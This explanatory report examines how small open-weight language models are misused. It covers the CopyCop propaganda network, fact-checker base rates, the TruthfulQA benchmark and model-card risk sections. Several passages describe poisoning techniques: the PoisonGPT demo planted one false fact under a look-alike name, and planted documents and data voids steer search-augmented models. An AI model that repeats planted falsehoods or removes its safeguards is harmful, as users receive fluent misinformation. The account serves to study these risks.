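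Giving the models material from Google or Wikipedia did not help significantly. In contrast, an earlier paper, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023), found that Google results made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 significantly more accurate. The two studies used different claims and methods, so they don't prove that small models make worse use of search results. But a small developer can't assume that adding a search engine will make a tool reliable.

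In the best-known example of harm from misplaced reliance on these models, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. Quelle and Bovet cite this incident when describing how much people already trusted language models with serious writing.

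ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, so this case didn't involve a small developer's model. It shows how a trained professional can rely on fluent text, but not how often small developers' medical or legal tools hurt anyone. Such harm would also be much harder to discover. The lawyers' opponents looked up the citations and couldn't find them, but nobody is paid to check the dose that a parent reads on her phone. If her child stays ill for an extra day, she may never suspect that the model's answer was the cause.

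### A high score for truthfulness

A small developer may also have a test score that seems to show a model is truthful. Kilcher had one for GPT-4chan, which he trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. On the model's card, ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, he warned readers not to interpret the model's outputs as correct or truthful. In the next sentence, he reported that it significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully.

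*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions were designed to catch falsehoods that a good text predictor will learn to repeat because people often repeat them, rather than errors caused by missing facts. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

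Larger models tended to give fewer truthful answers. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided stating anything false, so "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both passed. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

The test also has a multiple-choice version, in which the researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to several ready-made answers. GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the form with one true answer per question, where random guessing scores 22.6%. GPT-J and GPT-3 scored slightly lower, so Kilcher was right that his model had beaten them, but all three did no better than chance.

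Scores below chance are possible because the wrong answers are tempting. Someone who believed every myth in the test would score zero, while someone who guessed at random would score about 23%. Kurenkov suggested in The Gradient that the extra training had made GPT-4chan forget some of GPT-J's misconceptions and answer more randomly. He added that training GPT-J on random strings of characters should raise its score further. His explanation is the most plausible one, though he didn't test it.

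GPT-4chan also did better than the other two when it wrote its own answers. Kurenkov pointed out that irrelevant answers count as truthful, and that the automatic judge, itself a version of GPT-3, had probably never been trained on answers in the style of that message board. Kilcher later argued that he had meant to expose a flaw in the test, but Kurenkov could not find anywhere that Kilcher had presented the result that way.

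The multiple-choice version did turn out to have a serious flaw, though a different one. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions, because the wording of the answers hinted too strongly at which one was correct. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a new version and now recommend offering only two answers per question. The same paper reports that the most capable models now often get the highest scores, a reversal of the old pattern.

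The parent would learn little even from an excellent score on a sound version of the test. Lin and colleagues warned from the start that a model can do well on their general questions and still be untruthful in a specialised field. A model can correctly answer that coughing does not stop a heart attack and still give the wrong dose of medicine for a three-year-old.

### A checker used for the wrong job

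A fairly accurate factual tool can also do harm if people use its answers for a decision that needs greater accuracy. Developers could help by stating what their tools are for, but researchers who build fact-checking tools often don't. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and related tasks. They recorded, mainly from the introductions, who was supposed to use each tool, how, and for what purpose.

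They found that 56% of the papers were vague about how the tool would be used. In 31%, the tool would identify possible misinformation, but the paper did not discuss what should happen to it next. Somebody could delete it, label it or pass it to a journalist, and these actions have very different consequences when the tool is wrong. The vague accounts rarely mentioned who would use the tool. Some papers may have been clearer later on, but a developer looking for a ready-made checker may not read that far.

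Only 4% of the papers clearly proposed automatic moderation, and half of those, about two papers, suggested deleting whatever the tool classified as false. The larger problem is that many papers left users of the tool to decide what to do with that content.

Suppose a volunteer builds a checker that sorts posts for human review, and the owner of a small forum uses it to delete them instead. The forum has 1,000 posts, of which 50 are false. The checker catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

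| | Deleted | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True posts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 deletions, 95 (68%) are mistakes. Yet the checker classified 900 of the 1,000 posts correctly, so the volunteer can honestly describe it as 90% accurate. The forum's owner may take this to mean that nine out of ten deletions will be right.

That would be true if half of the posts were false. The same checker would then delete 450 false posts and 50 true ones, so only 10% of the deletions would be mistakes. Developers often test checkers on collections with a large share of false claims, partly because professional fact-checkers concentrate on claims they suspect. About 90% of the claims in the database that Fontana and colleagues used were false, though they drew a more balanced sample from it. A checker that performs well on such a collection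 can do badly on a forum where most posts are true.

The checker is quite useful for its intended job. At a minute per post, a human reviewer would need almost 17 hours to read the whole forum but only 2 hours and 20 minutes to read the 140 flagged posts, and could restore the 95 true ones. Without a reviewer, the checker would have to be far more accurate. To keep mistakes to a tenth of deletions while still catching 45 false posts, it could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 true ones, about 0.5% instead of 10%.

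## How are these models used to spread false information?

Language models can give false answers to people who want true ones, such as a parent asking about a dose of medicine. They can also write fluent falsehoods on any subject for people who want them. The best-documented example of this deliberate use is a Russian network of fake news websites, which probably used a model that a small developer had modified and published for anyone to download.

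### CopyCop's newspapers

In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future attributed more than 300 websites created in 2025 to the network, which is known as CopyCop or Storm-1516. At least 141 posed as French news outlets, 35 were aimed at Americans and 94 at Germany's federal election. Several others posed as a fact-checking organisation called Truefact and published in languages including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A fake fact-checker is useful to a propagandist because readers who doubt a story may look for a fact-check.

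Recorded Future judged that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, very likely ran the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm that the think tank financed his work. They also show that an associate, who belongs to the GRU according to earlier press reports, regularly sent him proof of payment for the websites in 2022 and 2023.

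*„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the leak includes a simulation of a program Dougan developed to spread AI-assisted articles in bulk. Dougan is therefore a small developer himself, an application builder who used other people's models, although an intelligence service helped pay for his servers. He seems to have earned very little from it. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes him as broke by 2026 and furious that Russia's own internet restrictions might cut him off.

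The websites mostly publish ordinary news that a language model has rewritten, often with a political slant, so that each site looks like a working newspaper. Occasionally they also publish a story fabricated for the campaign, such as one based on a forged document or an interview with a fake whistleblower. Sympathetic influencers then share these stories.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,646 of the network's French articles from 84 sites. One article, about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, ended with a checklist of the model's ten instructions and notes on how it had met each one. The instructions included rewriting an existing article in French, removing mentions of other media, condemning President Macron and President Zelensky, writing positively about Putin, and dwelling on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. According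 to the model's note on that last instruction, the original did not mention them, but the model had added some economic criticism anyway.

One checklist isn't enough to show that every article was written with the same instructions, but the rest of the collection fits those instructions fairly well. On average, only 11% of an article's sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32% in newspaper articles on similar subjects, as one would expect if the model was removing sources. Some of the complaints about the government were also rather forced. One article accused it of worsening the economic situation by ignoring the theft of expensive bicycles.

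### Which model wrote the articles?

Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop's operators probably ran an unrestricted version of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, on their own servers. It named two candidates from the many such versions in circulation. Both have eight billion weights and were published by small developers.

Part of the evidence came from chatbot-style messages left in the articles. In February 2025, one of the American sites published an article that included a message listing the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, as January 2023.

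At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles he could use to fine-tune Western models, and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In June he told French television that he ran such models himself instead of paying for a commercial service. The footage showed a script for running them.

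Recorded Future narrowed "an uncensored Llama" down to two models by looking for the most popular unrestricted versions that roughly matched the cutoff date.

Dougan's remarks are fairly strong evidence that he used some version of Llama, because the script and a login page on servers linked to him support what he said. The cutoff date is weaker evidence. Recorded Future gives the original model's cutoff as March 2023, not January, and points out that models are often inexact about their own cutoff. Popularity is weaker still, because what most people download is little guide to what Dougan downloaded. If Dougan did fine-tune a model on TASS articles, the one he used was a modified version of a published model.

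Recorded Future's wording varies from "likely" in one passage to "potentially" in another. It is also unclear which model the two candidates are based on, since Recorded Future describes both as versions of Llama 3.1, while Icard and colleagues describe them as versions of the earlier Llama 3.

Icard and colleagues tested the judgement independently. Their method relies on a tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human writing when asked to rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite both CopyCop's articles and the newspaper articles, and scored each result like this:

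similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing. If one of the candidate models had written CopyCop's articles, it should have changed them less than it changed the newspaper's articles.

Both unrestricted candidates changed CopyCop's articles less, but so did Meta's own Llama 3.1 and two models that nobody had suspected, Mistral and a model based on it. The difference was largest for Mistral. Of the other two models, Qwen showed no clear difference and Gemma changed the articles more. The researchers could not easily test many others because each model needed about 95 hours on a graphics processor.

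The result is therefore consistent with Llama 3 but doesn't rule out Mistral. It also can't show whether the operators used an unrestricted version, because Meta's own model passed the same test. The main evidence on that question is still what Dougan said. This is awkward for the developers of the two candidate models, because a security company has publicly linked both models to Russian military intelligence, and the operators may have used only one of them or neither.

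Whichever model wrote the articles, it seems to have followed instructions poorly. Icard and colleagues used another language model to look for leftovers like the checklist, and it flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 of them, the model that wrote the article commented on its instructions or its source. In 81 it adopted a persona, usually an expert with over 30 years of experience, and in 42 it switched to English, as in "Toutef however". These counts are approximate because the researchers didn't compare them with human judgements, and they cover only errors visible to readers.

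Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's restrictions may have damaged its ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, but unmodified small models also make such mistakes, and an editor who read the articles before publishing them would have caught most of these. The network may also have been careless before it used this model. Recorded Future (2024) had already found stray AI prompts in the articles in its first report on the network, in May 2024, only weeks after Meta released Llama 3.

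### PoisonGPT and the missing letter

Besides using a model to write falsehoods, as CopyCop did, someone can put a falsehood into a model so that the people who use it spread the falsehood unknowingly. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with GPT-J, the EleutherAI model that WormGPT's seller said he had used. The company altered GPT-J to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon, and left the model otherwise almost unchanged. It then uploaded the altered model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

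PoisonGPT's page on Hugging Face warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not mention the false answer, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for being deceptive. Mithril's chief executive, Daniel Huynh, thought most of them knew what they were downloading and wanted to study it. He had a commercial interest in the demonstration because his company was about to launch a product for certifying how a model had been trained.

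In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin report that the altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. The small difference is not very surprising, because the test is about toxic language and is unrelated to the moon. A broad test of factual knowledge would hardly have been better at detecting the change. Even if a 1,000-question test happened to include the relevant question, one changed answer would move the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

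Suppose somebody copies the hobbyist's leaflet model, changes the maximum dose it gives for one medicine, and publishes the copy under a similar name. A clinic could try the copy on fifty leaflets, get fifty good summaries and reasonably conclude that it works. Testing it on the clinic's own medicines would be better than relying on a general score, but would reveal the change only if the clinic tested the medicine whose dose was changed.

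Users therefore also need to know where a model came from. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the organisation's real name, so in this case reading the name carefully would have been enough. Checking the name helps less with the many models that people get from repackagers. Quantising a model legitimately changes the file throughout, so a user can't detect tampering just by checking whether a quantised copy matches the original.

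The developer whose model somebody copies has even less control. The hobbyist would get the complaints about the wrong dose, and might spend days looking for a fault that her model didn't have. She could ask Hugging Face to remove the copy once she found it. Huynh and Hardouin say that Hugging Face disabled their copy because they had publicly admitted what it was. It would probably have stayed up longer if they had kept quiet.

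### When a machine reads the falsehoods

Many question-answering systems first search a collection of documents, then have a language model write an answer from the passages they find. The search picks passages that closely match the question, whether or not they are true. A false passage on exactly the right subject can therefore rank near the top and make up a large share of the text the model receives, even if the collection contains millions of true passages about other subjects.

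*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) measured the effect in a simulation. The researchers used 1,500 general questions, to be answered from 21 million Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19, to be answered from 3.3 million news passages. For each question, they had GPT-3.5 write one false document and added it to the collection. The false text made up about 0.1% of the news collection and at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection.

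The number of correct answers fell by 14% to 87%, depending on the system and the kind of falsehood. In the worst case, a system that searched by keywords went from answering 28.2% of the general questions correctly to 3.5%. GPT-3.5 also made accidental errors when the researchers asked it only for background documents, and these errors reduced the best system's correct answers by 5% on the general questions and 15% on the news questions.

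Giving the model more passages to read hardly helped. Dividing the passages into groups, having the model answer from each group and taking a majority vote produced 11% to 23% more correct answers, but required running the model several times per question.

The models in this study are now very old, and the simulation favored the attacker, who knew every question in advance and planted a document for each. The 87% figure is best treated as a historical result that shows how little false text was needed to mislead a system of that period. It doesn't measure how often people managed to plant such text.

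GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, with access to search on the real web. The questions covered claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news barely covers. One asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

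An answer that attributes a claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and adds that nobody has confirmed it counts as repeating the claim, but it is a pretty good answer and not misleading. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. Those are about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's. Mistral was also inconsistent when asked about Volnoye eight times, sometimes stating the claim as fact and sometimes replying that there was no evidence for it.

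These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023. GDI deliberately chose subjects on which a model would find few other sources, so its percentages don't apply to ordinary questions. Many of the claims also came from official Russian media, which may not have used a model to write them. But both studies suggest that models are more easily misled when they have little other information to draw on. In the 2023 study, performance fell more on the news questions than on the Wikipedia questions, which the researchers attributed to the news collection containing fewer useful sources.

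A small developer who adds web search to a model also adds this weakness. If the leaflet hobbyist did this, a question about an obscure brand might turn up only a few pages, and the counterfeiter could have written half of them.

GDI ran a small test of blocking known bad sites, with discouraging results. Blocking a list of 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to 1. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim either way, 10 and 13 of the 34. The numbers are too small to show whether the list helped.

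In January 2025, Dougan spoke of influencing language models through what they read. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans from another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, for a network of Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks meant to sway chatbots. The plans are good evidence of what the agency wanted, but it depends on government contracts and so has a strong incentive to promise a lot.

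### How much of it do people read and believe?

CopyCop put out more false claims in 2025 than the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, according to Euromaidan Press. Falsehoods are also cheaper to write than to check. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven leading models wrote 5,880 false or misleading articles, and writing an article cost between 3 and 169 times less than having an AI agent verify it. Small models that run on the operator's own machine are unlikely to make the writing more expensive. But this cost difference matters only if an article has readers, because an unread article doesn't need to be checked.

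Much of CopyCop's output may be like that. Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future found, only 6 had carried one of the campaign's own stories or received a mention on social media by September 2025. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. They may have been held in reserve, since the network registers sites in batches and often leaves them idle until it needs them. The 84 French sites in Icard and colleagues' collection have all shut down.

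Recorded Future says that stories from the campaign routinely reach steps three and four on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. At step three, a story has spread on several social media platforms, and at step four it has spread beyond them, for example into the mainstream press. In 2026 the network was active before two German state elections, and Hock reports that its influencers have given some of its content significant reach.

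The stories that spread widely are mostly the specially made ones, though, and they rely heavily on forged documents, staged videos and the influencers who share them. The language model mainly supplies the filler published around them. One apparent exception is a June 2025 story about an enormous Russian attack supposedly planned on Ukraine, which one site published with the model's closing remarks still attached. Recorded Future found that the story then spread to two other outlets, both part of Russian influence networks.

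Wide reach also doesn't show that a story persuaded anyone. People can share a story because it convinced them, because they already believed it, or because they are making fun of it. Recorded Future counted websites and followed stories across platforms, and GDI counted what chatbots repeated, but neither asked readers what they thought before and after. To show that CopyCop changed anyone's mind, a study would have to compare people who saw its stories with similar people who didn't. It would also have to test whether readers trusted a forged document more because it appeared beside a few hundred rewritten articles about bicycle thefts and the weather, to show that the language model mattered.

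## Why do developers fail to foresee misuse?

The leaflet hobbyist and AI Dungeon's Nick Walton both failed to foresee misuse that an informed outsider could have predicted, but a few cases like these can't show how often that happens. Model cards give a broader view, because developers usually write them around release, before most of the harm occurs.

### What developers write about risk

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), is the largest analysis of what model cards contain. They collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and found that 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse, out-of-scope use or a similar subject.

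About 85% of these risk sections (54,448) had no substantive information. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left Hugging Face's default template unchanged, including its request for details of the risks. Some others only referred readers to another model's card. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, described any risk, and only 2,672 had a risk section that wasn't a copy of another.

The proportion was higher in an earlier collection from October 2022, in which about 4,200 of 32,111 cards (13%) described a risk. The number of such cards has since more than doubled, but the total has grown fourteenfold. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who fine-tune a well-known model often reuse its risk section. Many of the new cards probably also belong to quick experiments that hardly anyone downloads, where an empty risk section does little harm.

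Popular models have fuller cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-specific fields for 75% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. In a broader set of 97,940 models, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found entries for technical limitations for only 17% and for safety risks for 10%. Its method probably misses a lot, because it left the intended-use field empty for every model, although many cards state an intended use.

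Developers also write more about how a model works than about how people should use it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face cards for models of various types and sizes. Over 90% described the model's architecture, test scores and computing needs. Roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope use and 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Information about usage appeared under 97 different section names, so even a careful reader might miss it.

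To learn what the warnings were about, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, started with 2,347 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub. They removed those that didn't discuss ethics or that repeated others, which left 265. They coded a passage as misuse if it concerned people who know a model's risks and deliberately use it to do harm, and as out-of-scope use if it named a situation where the model was unsuitable or the stakes were too high.

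Misuse came up in 56 of the 265 documents and out-of-scope use in 71. Of the 82 mentions of misuse, 63% concerned harmful or offensive content, 18% disinformation and propaganda, and 11% privacy violations. There was no separate category for fraud.

Just over half of the 87 mentions of out-of-scope use ruled out critical tasks, which Gao and colleagues (2024) define to include writing factually correct text. Some cards explain that the model was not trained to produce "factual or true representations of people or events". The developers of those models had therefore foreseen, in general terms, the mistake made by the parent who asks the leaflet model for a dose, but she might never read the card.

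### Warnings compared with recorded harm

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers named with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm and failures involving AI, mostly taken from news reports. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and to sort both the risks and the incidents into seven categories:

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
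|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap in the developers' warnings is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. Researchers gave malicious use more attention than developers did. It accounts for 17% of the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. Developers seem to be improving. The share of malicious use among the distinct risks on their cards rose fourfold between 2022 and 2024, though only to 4%.

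The gap may exaggerate how much developers overlook. Suppose every card listed 24 technical limitations and one warning about fraud. Malicious use would then make up only 4% of the mentions, even though every developer had foreseen it. The count also includes duplicates, so if a thousand developers copy another developer's list of limitations, every copy is counted.

The incidents also cover every kind of AI, including warehouse robots, and both examples of malicious use that Rao and colleagues describe are deepfake videos. Most of the models on Hugging Face at the time were language models, whose misuse is harder for journalists to spot. Nobody matched a model's card with harm done by the same model. The comparison therefore shows that developers write mostly about faults in the model and much less about what other people might do with it, but it can't show that a particular developer was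 taken by surprise.

The 2% for over-reliance is probably too low. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, classified 874 incidents from the same database by hand. They attributed 28% to malicious use, fairly close to Rao and colleagues' figure, but 31% to irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a model's answers. The figures probably differ mainly because Gao's team allowed an incident to have several causes, while Rao and colleagues gave each incident one category. In 15% of the incidents Gao's team classified, an unreliable model and an unsuitable use occurred together. Rao and colleagues would probably have filed the parent's wrong dose under misinformation or system failure.

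### What developers told interviewers

Two research teams interviewed developers about these problems. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in the United States and Europe who had published and documented generative AI models. Eight of them worked at least partly as individuals, including three who worked only as individuals. Gao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners and also interviewed people who build software on existing models, analysing 16 of the interviews. Of those 16 interviewees, one worked on an open-source project and five worked for small organisations.

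Both samples are small, and lone developers are a minority in each. People who volunteer for an interview about documentation are also likely to care about it more than most.

Some participants didn't know what their model could be used for. One had built a model that detected empathy in text and had found its proper use easy to define. He felt he couldn't do the same for a large language model, and called listing its possible misuses a "speculative guess". He asked colleagues to test his model, but found this too unsystematic, so he turned to his company's lawyers. They told him about kinds of misuse he had not considered, but hobbyists rarely have lawyers to ask. An academic developer told Tang and colleagues that people who build models aren't necessarily trained to evaluate harmful output and don't know where to start.

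Responsibility was also unclear. One participant, who fine-tuned models partly on his own, didn't report possible gender bias because the data and the original model were public and somebody else might be checking them. The open-source developer in the other study said that many people choose Meta's models and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Developers may also be relying on the people who use their models. A participant who made smaller versions of large models told users to check the quality again for their own purpose.

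When one developer fine-tunes another's model, each can reasonably assume that the other has checked for misuse. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so the original developer's tests may no longer apply. In the leaflet case, the original developer knows that criminals use language models but has never thought about medicine leaflets, while the hobbyist knows leaflets well but assumes that the original developer has dealt with criminals. Foreseeing the counterfeiter's idea requires thinking about criminals and leaflets together, so both developers can easily miss it.

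Many developers also lack time and help. In the survey by Gao and colleagues (2025), 83% agreed that a shortage of staff made it hard to deal with AI failures, and 74% said the same of money and time. Interviewees did most of their checking during development and testing. Only three of the 16 described working out beforehand who would use the software and what would be sensitive for them. A conversation with a pharmacist would help the hobbyist most at that early stage.

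Finally, developers who publish weights can't see how people use them, so they learn little from one release that would help with the next. They often don't ask users, even when users could tell them. Of the practices in the survey, collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common, and 13% of respondents never did it. Several developers who ran open-source projects said they released their software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback afterwards. Walton's players at least discussed their stories in public, but the counterfeiter is unlikely to tell a developer about the misuse.

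### Do developers foresee misuse but leave it out?

An empty risk section may also mean that the developer foresaw the misuse but saw no reason to write it down. Several people interviewed by Tang and colleagues gave answers like this. A developer of storytelling models worried that describing appropriate use could make him liable for misuse. He preferred a licence that disclaimed all responsibility, and argued that "documentation doesn't prevent any risk". Another participant's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card, explaining that "we just provide the files". A third, asked why his card had no detailed limitations, replied, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses".

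Readers gave developers little encouragement either. One participant had documented ethical issues at length but never received feedback on his section about bias and limitations. Another said that people thought such a section was good but unnecessary. Chae and colleagues found that, among the 500 most downloaded models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and related subjects. The developer's identity mattered more, with Meta and Google using far more safety-related terms than Qwen, the model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This suggests that a larger audience did not give developers a strong reason to write about risk. However, all 500 models were popular, so the result is weak evidence about whether a hobbyist with 50 downloads would write more for 50,000.

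The interview and survey answers suggest that many developers could foresee misuse if prompted but don't think of it unprompted. Only 5 of the 16 interviewees raised malicious use, while 13 raised harmful or biased output. Among survey respondents, who were asked about malicious use directly, 87% rated it as very or extremely important to address. However, the interviewees and survey respondents were different people, and it is easy to call something important on a questionnaire.

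Some evidence also suggests that developers fail to foresee misuse, rather than foreseeing it and keeping quiet. The developers of the 9,668 informative cards wrote or copied a section about risk and could have added a line about fraud in a minute, but their cards mainly cover bias and technical faults. This isn't conclusive, because mentioning bias is conventional and safe, while mentioning fraud might look like an admission or even an advertisement. The developer who consulted lawyers is a clearer case, because he tried to anticipate misuse and still missed some of it.

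Both explanations are probably true of some developers, and the lack of incentive may cause the lack of foresight. Someone who expects nobody to read the risk section has little reason to spend time imagining what criminals might do. Readers can't tell from the model card alone which explanation applies, because a developer who never thought of counterfeiters and one who thought of them but said nothing would both leave the section blank.

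A better test would be to ask a few hundred developers, in confidence and before release, which misuses they had considered. Researchers could then compare the answers with the published model cards and with any later harm. If a misuse appeared in a developer's confidential answer but not on the model card, the developer had foreseen it and left it out. If it appeared in neither, the developer had probably not thought of it.

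To test these remedies, researchers could randomly assign developers to three groups. They would pay the first group for each specific, plausible misuse added to their model cards, give the second a list of past incidents involving similar models, and give the third neither. This would separate the effect of motivation from the effect of information. Payment adds no information, so if paid developers produced good warnings within a few minutes, they must have known most of the misuses already. Given a week, they might do new research for the money, which would make the result harder to interpret.

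Researchers could also look at what developers do, since a developer who fears liability may take precautions without writing about them. Murat Ayfer's captcha for Philosopher AI is an example of such evidence. The absence of a precaution is much weaker evidence, as Yannic Kilcher's unrestricted release of GPT-4chan shows.

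## How common is the misuse, and how much does one more release add?

A developer who foresees a misuse still has to judge how likely it is, and whether holding the model back would prevent it. Nobody has good figures for either. Downloaded models run on private machines, so researchers count what they can see from outside, mostly applications, modified models and badly secured servers.

### Thousands of unrestricted versions

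In September 2026 the AI security company 10a Labs published the most recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by Garcia, May and colleagues (2026). The team searched Hugging Face for terms that typically advertise an unrestricted version of a model, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and reviewed everything 15 prolific makers had published. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories they found and exclude the irrelevant ones, which made up 30%.

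The rest included 3,471 original unrestricted versions, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies in compressed formats that ordinary computers can run. At least 1,055 accounts had made an original, and 61% of those accounts had made only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts having made 52% of the copies. One of the three belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which were on the list. He seems to convert nearly everything, so he may hardly have noticed which models refuse requests.

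Makers published about 89 original unrestricted versions of models a month until November 2025, when a program that automates making them appeared, and about 338 a month after that. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes a similar rise. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one popular method by then, up from about 600 in 2024. Unrestricted versions and their copies still make up less than 1% of the models on Hugging Face.

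The 10a Labs figures are approximate. GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass and nobody checked a sample, so the error rate is unknown. A search for advertising words would also miss an unrestricted version with an ordinary name. The survey covered only Hugging Face for models and GitHub for applications.

Two surveys from 2025 reached higher totals. According to Garcia and colleagues, one of them, by Sokhansanj, profiled 8,608 unrestricted models. It found that such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so "unrestricted" is a slight exaggeration.

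The other survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 unrestricted models. The team started with 1,218 known examples and followed the recorded family links between 17,104 models and the data used to train them. They then tested a random sample of 84 models from their list, and all 84 lacked restrictions. If the sample was fair, probably fewer than 4% of the listed models were included by mistake. This is a much better check than the one 10a Labs made, although it can't show how many models the method missed.

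The 11,598 is close to 10a Labs' total for originals and copies together only by coincidence. Lin and colleagues counted any model without effective safeguards, whether someone had removed them or nobody had added them. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary text predictor that the French company Mistral released without safeguards. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted to fine-tune it themselves.

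### From an available model to a victim

A model's presence on a hub shows only that people can use it. To find out what they build with such models, Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an unrestricted version. Their AI classifier judged 411 (25%) explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve either good or bad purposes. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents.

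The 25% figure rests on a broad definition of "explicitly malicious". The survey's definition covers hacking, fraud and malicious software, but also content that exploits the lack of restrictions, which could include a good deal of sexual fiction. Only nine of the applications were dedicated generators of malicious software. A security tool's code also doesn't show whether its user is testing their own network or attacking someone else's.

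The survey also measured what the applications were designed to do, not how much they were used, so a student's abandoned weekend project counted as much as a service with paying customers. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), or roughly seven each. But criminals who want to make money have little reason to publish their code, so the survey may also have missed the applications that do the most harm. Lin and colleagues looked in more places and found 52 web applications that ran on models from their list, 229 applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. One of the web applications reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month.

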